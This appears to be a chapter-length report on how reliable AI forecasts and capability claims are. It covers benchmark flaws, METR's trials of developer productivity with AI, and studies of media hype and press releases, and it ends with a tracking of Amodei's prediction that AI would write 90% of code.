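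OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but then found that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed some broken ones. Some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions.

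Leaked test questions may partly explain why scores on older public benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU rose faster than forecasters expected. They can't explain AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. No one could have leaked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, because none existed.

### From a passed test to finished work

Even a sound test with no leaks may cover only a small part of a job. Epoch AI found that SWE-bench Verified mostly measures whether AI can make simple changes to existing software. The people who checked the problems estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the software would fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. They thought only three of the 500 would take more than four hours.

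Software also has to satisfy the people who maintain it. In an experiment METR (2026) reported in March, four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the AI's approval rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

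After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some changes were badly written, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human programmer normally can. METR therefore doesn't regard the result as evidence of a fundamental limit, and thinks better instructions could probably have fixed many of the faults. But anyone who took a score of 60% to mean that AI could finish 60% of such work unaided would have expected far too much.

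### Programmers who felt faster

In a randomized trial, METR researchers tested whether personal experience is a better guide than a benchmark to what AI does for people's own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

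The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which took two hours on average. They estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they typically recorded their screens as they worked.

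Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1

so a result of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. They also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 for accuracy.

| | Change in time | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
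| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the programmers down, yet after the trial they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. Both groups of experts were less accurate than the programmers, even though the experts had read a detailed description of the trial.

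The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so its size is very uncertain. It is much clearer that the programmers misjudged AI's effect, since even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from the saving they thought they had made. They had no easy way to notice the mistake, because nobody did the same task both with AI and without it.

The trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and had strict standards. In an earlier experiment, programmers using AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster, but that was a much easier task of a kind common in training data. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well save time even for programmers like those in the trial.

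METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It involved 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new programmers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR wrote these results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", which readers can easily mistake for slowdowns.

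METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. Across all ten, AI would cut her time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. But if she doesn't submit the two long tasks because she dreads having to do them by hand, the researchers would measure a saving of only 10%.

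Another problem was that one programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR thinks that AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026, and that its figures understate the benefit. But people may refuse to work without AI because they find doing so unpleasant, even if AI saves them little time. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The programmers in the first trial had also been sure that AI was helping.

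Without a reliable trial, researchers have to rely more on what people report. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable AI made their work, they gave lower median estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher may build an interactive chart in a tenth of the usual time, but the chart may add little to the project.

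METR suspects that even the lower estimates may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Staff at AI companies also report large gains. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

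Still, these employees were probably right that AI was helping. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's programmers were adding eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In November, METR concluded that AI's help probably accounted for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. The programmers in the 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI saved them time at all, but a year later the main doubt was how much time it saved.

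### Judging from a few answers

Most people have seen AI answer only a small number of questions and have to guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 kinds of task. Participants saw a right or wrong answer to one question and predicted whether the answer to another would be right. Their predictions followed consistent patterns, but the performance of AI systems often didn't fit those patterns. When the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

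To see how this can happen, suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *c*. If a user thinks the chance of a right answer is *p*, she expects to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

A person gains on average from using a model only if its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from a mistake divided by the benefit of a right answer. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, she should use the model only where she thinks it is more than 90% reliable. A weak model rarely seems that reliable, so she gives it only a few very easy questions. When a stronger model answers a difficult chemistry question well, she starts to trust it with drug doses too. If it is right about doses only 80% of the time, she is worse off on average using the stronger model.

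The same habit can make people underrate AI. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may wrongly assume it is hopeless at algebra, because a person who made that mistake probably would be.

The way a system presents its answers also affects how far people trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely AI answers were to be correct. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people overestimated their accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the explanations to express more doubt when the model was less certain. With these explanations, people judged accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

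## Do journalists exaggerate AI?

Some journalists have exaggerated AI. Examples include the New York Times on the perceptron in 1958, Life on Shakey in 1970, and the Guardian's 2015 headline about permanent backseat drivers. To find out how common this is, researchers classify large samples of news articles, usually by whether they present AI favourably or unfavourably. Business and technology outlets mostly write favourably about AI, while several leading general newspapers are more critical. But a favourable article isn't necessarily over-optimistic, and these researchers have rarely checked whether journalists expect advances in AI too soon.

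### Evidence for the charge

In 2018 a team at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford analysed eight months of articles about AI in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from running shoes to sex robots. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problems it was supposed to solve.

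The team's other well-known figure is 33%, but two accounts differ on what it measures. According to the institute's summary, a third of the articles relied on industry sources. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writes that a third of the "unique sources" came from industry. By that measure, Musk counts as one source even if twenty articles quote him. Nielsen's version fits better with Brennen and Nielsen's original factsheet, *An Industry-Led Debate*, which reports that more sources came from industry than from anywhere else. In both accounts, industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities did.

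Neither figure shows that the articles were wrong. A reporter can write a sceptical article about a product launch, and a company engineer can describe a product accurately. The team's later article, *What to expect when you’re expecting robots*, comes closer to showing exaggeration. It argues that British outlets led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve nearly any problem. This argument depends on the researchers' interpretation of the articles, not on a count.

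Nielsen also cites a Canadian report that found few critical voices in the country's established media, and a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues examined 30 studies. Most of those studies found "largely positive evaluations" of AI.

Two newer studies found the same imbalance in headlines. One of them, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, applies sentiment analysis, which sorts text by emotional tone, to 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. It rates 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative. The paper calls this an "optimistic bias", but about 77% of the headlines were neither positive nor negative.

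For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), the Danish journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg went through 1,189 articles from 2025 by hand, mostly from print editions, and kept the 498 that were really about AI in Danish companies. They judged each article's tone from its headline and subheading, and rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. They had first tried a five-point scale on ten articles, but all three agreed on the tone only a quarter of the time, so they reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative. They agreed more often in a second trial, but it used the same ten articles.

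### Newspapers that were more critical than expected

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Three trained graduate students read the articles in full and recorded 40 features of each, including whether it emphasized AI's benefits or its problems, risks or limitations. When they coded the same articles, they usually agreed closely.

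Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. This small lead for benefits is mostly due to the Wall Street Journal, which published almost half of the articles. If the three newspapers counted equally, the figures would be 42% and 40%.

Grand promises were rare, and they usually took up a sentence or two and were connected with someone developing the product. More articles said AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. In July 2021, for example, the New York Times called IBM's Watson a "sobering example" of hype and hubris. The newspapers hardly ever mentioned artificial general intelligence, and when they did, they tended to criticize the idea as unrealistic.

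João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a similar conclusion about the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They examined their coverage of AI from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the first ten months of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more criticism and uncertainty than the usual complaint about hype suggests. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. But the newspapers also treated AI's arrival as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of the big technology companies.

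The largest of these studies, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), compares 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. It used the AI models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assess each article's tone and summarize its moral in a sentence. North American articles were more likely than those from the other regions to have morals about risk, greed or bias, and less likely to have morals about progress or cooperation.

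Most of this caution went along with a negative tone that North American journalists also took on other subjects. Piper and Pearman also analysed 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. They estimated that a North American article had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI, compared with 41% if it was one of these other articles. In the other three regions, the chance for AI articles was between 13% and 15%. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than in AI coverage elsewhere, but only 5.0 points more common once Piper and Pearman allowed for its more negative tone, so about two thirds of the difference was associated with tone.

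### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of outlets. The table compares the newspapers Vicsek and colleagues studied with two groups from the Danish study.

| Outlet | Mainly favourable | Mainly unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 29% | 50% |
| New York Times | 38% | 43% |
| Wall Street Journal | 58% | 27% |
| Danish national news media | 38% | 34% |
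| Danish trade media | 54% | 11% |

The Wall Street Journal and the trade papers write for people who want to know what a technology can do for their business. National newspapers also cover workers, regulators and people treated unfairly by AI systems. The Danish sample included only articles about companies, which probably made it more favourable than AI coverage as a whole. But the Wall Street Journal's favourable articles mostly praised what AI was already doing, and some of its other articles attacked AI hype. It didn't use grander language about the future than the other two newspapers did.

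Researchers who read only headlines also get different results from those who read whole articles. Suppose an article headlined "Start-up launches AI tool for checking leases" quotes the founder saying that the tool will transform property law, then a solicitor describing the mistakes it made in her office. The headline is neutral, so a researcher who read nothing else would miss both the promise and the criticism. This may partly explain why three quarters of the headlines in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* had no clear tone, while Vicsek and colleagues found a leaning in more than four fifths of full articles.

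Results also depend on the period studied. Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman's *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022), an automated analysis of 3,098 articles, found that coverage became more critical over time, so a study of British articles from 2018 may be a poor guide to later ones. Tone can also change within months. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 by ten technology outlets, such as Wired and TechCrunch, and found a generally positive tone. In April 2024, positive sentiment made up 67% of the average article, but by July negative sentiment made up more than half.

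Some of that swing may come from the measuring tool, a language model trained on about 58 million tweets. It rates the emotional tone of a passage, which may have little to do with the writer's opinion of AI. A report of software finding deadly tumours that doctors had missed might score as negative because of the words "deadly" and "tumours", although it is good news about AI.

### Gloomy articles can also expect too much

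All these studies are mainly about whether journalists make AI sound good or bad. Mitchell accused the media of expecting it too soon. The two are easy to confuse because an excited article about a product often does both. Four invented headlines show the difference, assuming all four turn out to be wrong.

| | Expects too much, too soon | Expects too little |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | "Robot carers will look after every pensioner by next winter" | "AI will always be our helper, never our rival" |
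| Unfavourable | "AI will take every office job by next winter" | "Chatbots are a useless fad and won't improve" |

A researcher who codes for tone would put both headlines in each row in the same category. To test Mitchell's charge, she would have to distinguish the columns by recording what each article predicted, by when, and whether it happened.

The bottom left-hand corner has real examples. When Dario Amodei warned of high unemployment, he was predicting much faster change than the median expert did. A newspaper that repeated his warning without comment would count as negative about AI, but it would still be passing on an unusually bold forecast. Media scholars use the term "doomsday hype" for very high expectations of what AI will soon be able to do, combined with an emphasis on catastrophe. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) described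 the public conversation about AI as "part hype, part hysteria, part thoughtful debate", and the first two can both overstate the pace of change.

Vicsek and colleagues found little doomsday hype before ChatGPT's release. Only five of their 208 articles mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. They think later coverage probably contained more, but their sample ends too early to show this.

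Even a negative headline about a company can imply a high opinion of AI. Vestergaard and colleagues coded "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as negative. It is bad news for builders, but it implies that robots would have saved them money.

Cautious coverage can also be too pessimistic. On 29 June 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers thought it was "now time to reset expectations" after years of companies talking up AI. That same month, a Google model far exceeded forecasts on the MATH benchmark, and ChatGPT came out five months later. The researchers may well have been right that companies were exaggerating what their systems could do at the time, but readers who took the article as a forecast of slow progress would have been badly wrong.

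Most of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied made no explicit forecast about AI. Ninety per cent concentrated on the present, and the researchers suggest that an article about today's limitations can leave readers thinking that little will change. However, 41% compared the present with the future, and the vast majority of those predicted improvement. They were right, but a prediction that AI will get better is too vague to be judged too early or too late.

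In December 2024 a Nieman Lab contributor argued that journalists were taking artificial general intelligence too lightly, and compared this to newsrooms' decades of failing to take the scientific consensus on climate change seriously. The comparison is imperfect because climate scientists largely agreed, while AI researchers' dates for human-level AI differ by decades. But most forecasts scored since then have been too low, so journalists may have needed this warning at least as much as the usual one about hype.

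No study described here checks the accuracy of the predictions in a representative sample of news articles. Even the recent data are mostly about tone and themes. For example, the media-monitoring firm CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) uses 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 to assess how the media in 45 markets frame AI. There is good evidence that much business and technology coverage is favourable, but these studies don't show what share of journalists expected AI too soon.

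### How exaggeration gets into the news

When journalists do exaggerate, they often start with a company's own account of its product. Vicsek and colleagues sorted the articles they studied by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were talking about systems they were building.

| Who the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
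|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Sources probably influence coverage less than these figures suggest, because the kind of story affects whom a reporter calls. A short item about a new product may need only the company's comment, while an investigation of biased software will quote people the software harmed. Adding an independent expert to the product story wouldn't necessarily make it as critical as the investigation.

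Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still emphasized costs, compared with 7% of those in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read such articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own objections.

To challenge a claim about AI, a reporter has to know what to object to. J. Scott Brennen, who led the British study, told the Reuters Institute that AI coverage had developed while news organizations were cutting specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. If a company announces that its model beats doctors on a medical test, a specialist may know to ask whether the test questions were public and whether the model needed the images to answer them. A general reporter with an hour to write the story may not, and the company's press office will usually be the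 quickest to return her call.

Journalists also prefer to report things that are new, so they are more likely to write about a company that starts using AI than one that carries on without it. According to Eurostat, 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025, so 58% did not. But only 27 of the 498 Danish articles, or about 5%, were mainly about companies that used little or no AI. A reader who judged by the number of articles would think AI was far more widespread than it was, even if every article was accurate.

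Bad news attracts readers as well. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker says that people are naturally more inclined to engage with threatening news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, says he isn't surprised that the negative scenario gets more clicks. The most impressive promises and the most frightening warnings are therefore both likely to attract more readers than a modest forecast, such as a slight increase in the share of office work that AI assists with.

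*AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), which introduces a special issue of the journal Digital Journalism, treats hype as the product of a system that includes newsroom habits and working conditions as well as what technology companies say. These companies have their own reasons for making bold claims, and press releases are a common way for those claims to reach newspapers.

### What press releases add

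The best evidence on press releases comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific articles they described and the 668 resulting news stories. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the scientific article.

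They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the scientists had, applying a result from animals or cells to people, and turning a correlation into a cause. An example of the last is a newspaper reporting that wine causes stress when the study found only that stressed people drink more wine. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated.

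| Kind of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| People from animals or cells | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

In the 2011 sample, between 33% and 40% of the releases contained each kind of exaggeration. When a release was exaggerated, most of the news stories about it were too. The second sample showed the same pattern for causes and animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may explain the difference. If a study linked chocolate to better health and a press officer sensibly added that people shouldn't eat too much of it, the release counted as exaggerated.

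Sumner and colleagues also give these differences as odds ratios, which divide the odds of exaggeration after an exaggerated release by the odds after one that wasn't exaggerated. For causal claims in 2011, the odds ratio is

(0.81/0.19) / (0.18/0.82) ≈ 19

or 20 before rounding the percentages. This doesn't mean that exaggeration was twenty times as common in stories about exaggerated releases. It was 81/18, or four and a half times, as common.

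Journalists added some exaggeration of their own. Of the 261 stories about correlations, 92 followed an exaggerated release and 169 followed one that wasn't. The percentages imply that about 75 stories in the first group and 30 in the second were exaggerated. So roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, and the other three in ten exaggerated research that the release had reported faithfully.

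The comparison doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Some findings may tempt everyone to overstate them, and a scientist who exaggerated to the press office may have said the same thing to reporters. But the stories tended to match the particular release they followed, which suggests that more careful releases would help.

Press officers may exaggerate to get coverage, but exaggeration seemed to make little difference in the British studies. In 2011, 57% of releases with an exaggerated causal claim led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. In the second sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. However, a Dutch study of 129 releases found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the effect may vary between countries.

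Universities may have become more careful in their press releases after the 2014 study attracted wide publicity. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. But the margins of error overlap, and the fall in overstated claims in news stories was small enough to be due to chance.

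None of these releases came from an AI company, so the percentages can't be applied to AI news. Reporters covering AI may have a harder job. Sumner and colleagues could compare every press release with a peer-reviewed article, but an AI company can announce a product without publishing one, which leaves reporters with little to check the announcement against.

### Does coverage change what readers expect?

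Even if journalists do exaggerate, readers may not believe them. In *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine how exposure to AI in news and entertainment relates to people's estimates of AI development. They describe the two kinds of media as having "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways". But a link between news and expectations doesn't show which came first, since people who already think AI is about to change everything have more reason to read about it.

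Few other researchers have asked the public how soon they expect artificial general intelligence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published since 2011 and found that artificial general intelligence was "almost absent" from the empirical ones. Researchers had mostly asked whether people trusted or accepted AI.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how the wording and pictures in a message affected Americans' opinions about developing, funding and banning AI. *Generative AI and Disinformation* reports an experiment with 658 Dutch people, in which those who read an alarmist article about generative AI came to trust journalism less. The researchers had also expected the article to make readers more uncertain, but it didn't. The experiment doesn't show whether such articles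 change readers' forecasts about AI.

Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who followed technology news were more supportive, and so were people who watched science fiction. These habits may have made them more favourable, or an existing liking for technology may explain both the habits and the support.

News coverage does not seem to have convinced most people that AI is about to transform everything. In 2018 the public expected faster progress than experts did, but in the LEAP surveys of 2025, after more than two years of heavy coverage of ChatGPT and its rivals, the public usually expected less progress than the experts. People may have absorbed the newspapers' caution or discounted the promises.

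## Who gains from optimistic forecasts, and how do they spread?

Many of the boldest forecasts that reach the news come from people who gain if others believe them. An entrepreneur who convinces investors that her product is two years away may get the money to build it, while one who admits it could take ten may get nothing. This gives people a reason to exaggerate. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can also change what happens, by attracting investment.

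### When a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of what forecasts lead people to do. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe it as looking at the future instead of into it. Its central idea is that "promises are converted into requirements", as Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology*, a thesis whose examples include the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Once enough people believe a technology is coming, companies and governments start to plan for it. Engineers then have to deliver what began as a hope, and a company that does nothing risks falling behind. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

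In the extreme case, a forecast comes true because people believe it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) traces the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" to the sociologist Robert Merton, who used the example of a run on a bank. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

A promise about AI can usually bring itself about only in part, because money doesn't guarantee that the engineering will work. Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of building a certain system by 2030 without new investment and a 40% chance with it. If the chance of getting the investment is *f*, the chance of success is

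0.05(1 − *f*) + 0.40*f*

If a confident promise raises *f* from 20% to 80%, the chance of success rises from 12% to 33%. If the laboratory told investors that success was 90% likely, its promise greatly improved the chance of success but was still far too optimistic.

OpenAI's forecast about AGI helped to create a need for money, and some of that money depended on the company reorganising by a deadline. In December 2024 OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but, "at this scale of capital", needed ordinary shares. It therefore planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has to consider a public purpose as well as profit. A few days later, in *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI, and that it had once had no idea it would need "such a crazy amount of capital". In March 2025 the Japanese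 company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't reorganised by the end of the year. OpenAI finished reorganising in October.

This sequence doesn't prove that Altman's forecast persuaded anyone. Investors may have cared more that OpenAI's weekly users had roughly tripled to more than 300 million.

Dario Amodei described an early forecast in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of an event at an American think tank. Around 2019, when training a language model cost between $1,000 and $10,000, he and some colleagues at OpenAI forecast that models would keep improving even when training cost $10 billion. They also expected AI to earn billions of dollars within five years. Some of them left to found Anthropic, and by March 2025 Amodei thought that spending was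 growing about tenfold a year. The forecast came true partly because people who believed it spent the money. But this is Amodei's account in hindsight, and Brown and Michael warn that people often adjust their memories of what they expected to fit what happened.

Spending of this kind can affect the economy before AI does much work. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that spending in AI-related categories added 0.97 percentage points to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the fact-checking site Lenz. The figure mainly measures investment, such as buying computers and building data centres, so it doesn't contradict the forecasters who expected AI itself to change the economy slowly.

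### What each group gains

Researchers need grants, publications and good students, and all three are easier to get in a field that seems about to succeed. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and funding for the Dartmouth workshop, and to distinguish his approach from the older field of cybernetics.

Thais puts much of the responsibility for AI hype on researchers and developers. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times as much as in 2013, and investors expected quick results. Thais argues that this rewards researchers who exaggerate how fast and original their work is and play down doubts about safety, a pattern Rayner had earlier called the "novelty trap". In one case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to get better results for its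 marketing.

Thais supports the argument with earlier research and individual cases. These show that some people have exaggerated for money, but not how many, and Thais doesn't compare researchers who depend on private funding with those who don't. Investment grew during years of real technical progress, so some investors were probably responding to results. Thais also suggests causes that don't involve personal gain. For example, researchers may test a system only in tidy laboratory conditions, or report its predictions without working out how uncertain they are.

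Optimistic forecasts can help company leaders attract capital, customers and staff. An engineer with two job offers may choose the company she thinks is about to change the world, even if it pays less. Brown and Michael, who mostly studied medical technologies, point out that entrepreneurs can profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and governments are usually the ones harmed if the technology fails years later. By then, the entrepreneurs may have moved on. This applies less to founders who stay for a decade and need people to keep trusting them.

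Investors' interests depend on whether they have already bought. A fund considering buying shares in an AI company wants a realistic forecast so that it doesn't pay too much. Once it owns the shares, it gains if others become more hopeful.

Governments hope for economic growth and fear that rivals will get ahead. In the 1980s, Japan's plan for intelligent computers was one reason the United States and Britain spent more on AI. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that American limits on exporting advanced chips were "quite essential", because a rival with more chips could always build a better model. Such limits seem more urgent the sooner officials expect very powerful AI, and they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

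### Ninety per cent of the code

At the same event, on 10 March 2025, Amodei made one of the best-known AI forecasts of recent years. He predicted that AI would write 90% of the code, saying, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, though programmers would still decide what the software should do and check that it was secure.

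The forecast became bolder as it spread. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei correctly in its article, but its photo caption left out the "may" and had him saying that AI would be writing all code by "this time next year". Entrepreneur also reported that AI "will write all code for software engineers within a year". Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant. Fortune took him to mean everyone's, as did The Information when it returned to the forecast after the six months were up.

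Amodei narrowed the forecast when he defended it that autumn. He said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked if AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was "on many teams", though "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), an essay from an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

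Better figures have come out since. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) report Anthropic's numbers for May and November, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) covers Google. Two surveys, DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) and JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), asked programmers elsewhere to estimate the share of code written by AI. The main result of the JetBrains survey appears in Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026).

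| Whose code | When | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Redwood Research's estimate) | October 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | 90% |
| Google | autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Developers at more than 500 organisations (DX) | end of 2025 | 22% |
| Developers at more than 500 organisations (DX) | early 2026 | 27% |
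| Over 15,000 developers worldwide (JetBrains) | May–July 2026 | 47% |

Amodei's forecast was badly wrong about programmers as a whole at his deadline, and it still hadn't come true for them in the middle of 2026. It came true at Anthropic about a year late. Redwood Research had guessed that Anthropic would need nine to fifteen months from the date of the forecast, or until June 2026 at the latest. The share was a little over 80% in May, so even this skeptical estimate was probably slightly too early.

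The survey figures are rough because programmers may not know how much of their code AI wrote. DX warns in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) that some may overstate the share if they think using AI makes them look productive. Company employees can also overstate it in public. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later Anthropic's figure was just over 80%, though Cherny may have counted differently.

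The share of code written by AI, even when accurate, is a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then gets an AI agent that writes another 900 for charts and small tools she would not otherwise have made. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still writes as much by hand as before. Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, its engineers would become less than twice as productive.

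Amodei has since made a bolder forecast. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be only six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work.

### Agents in the workforce

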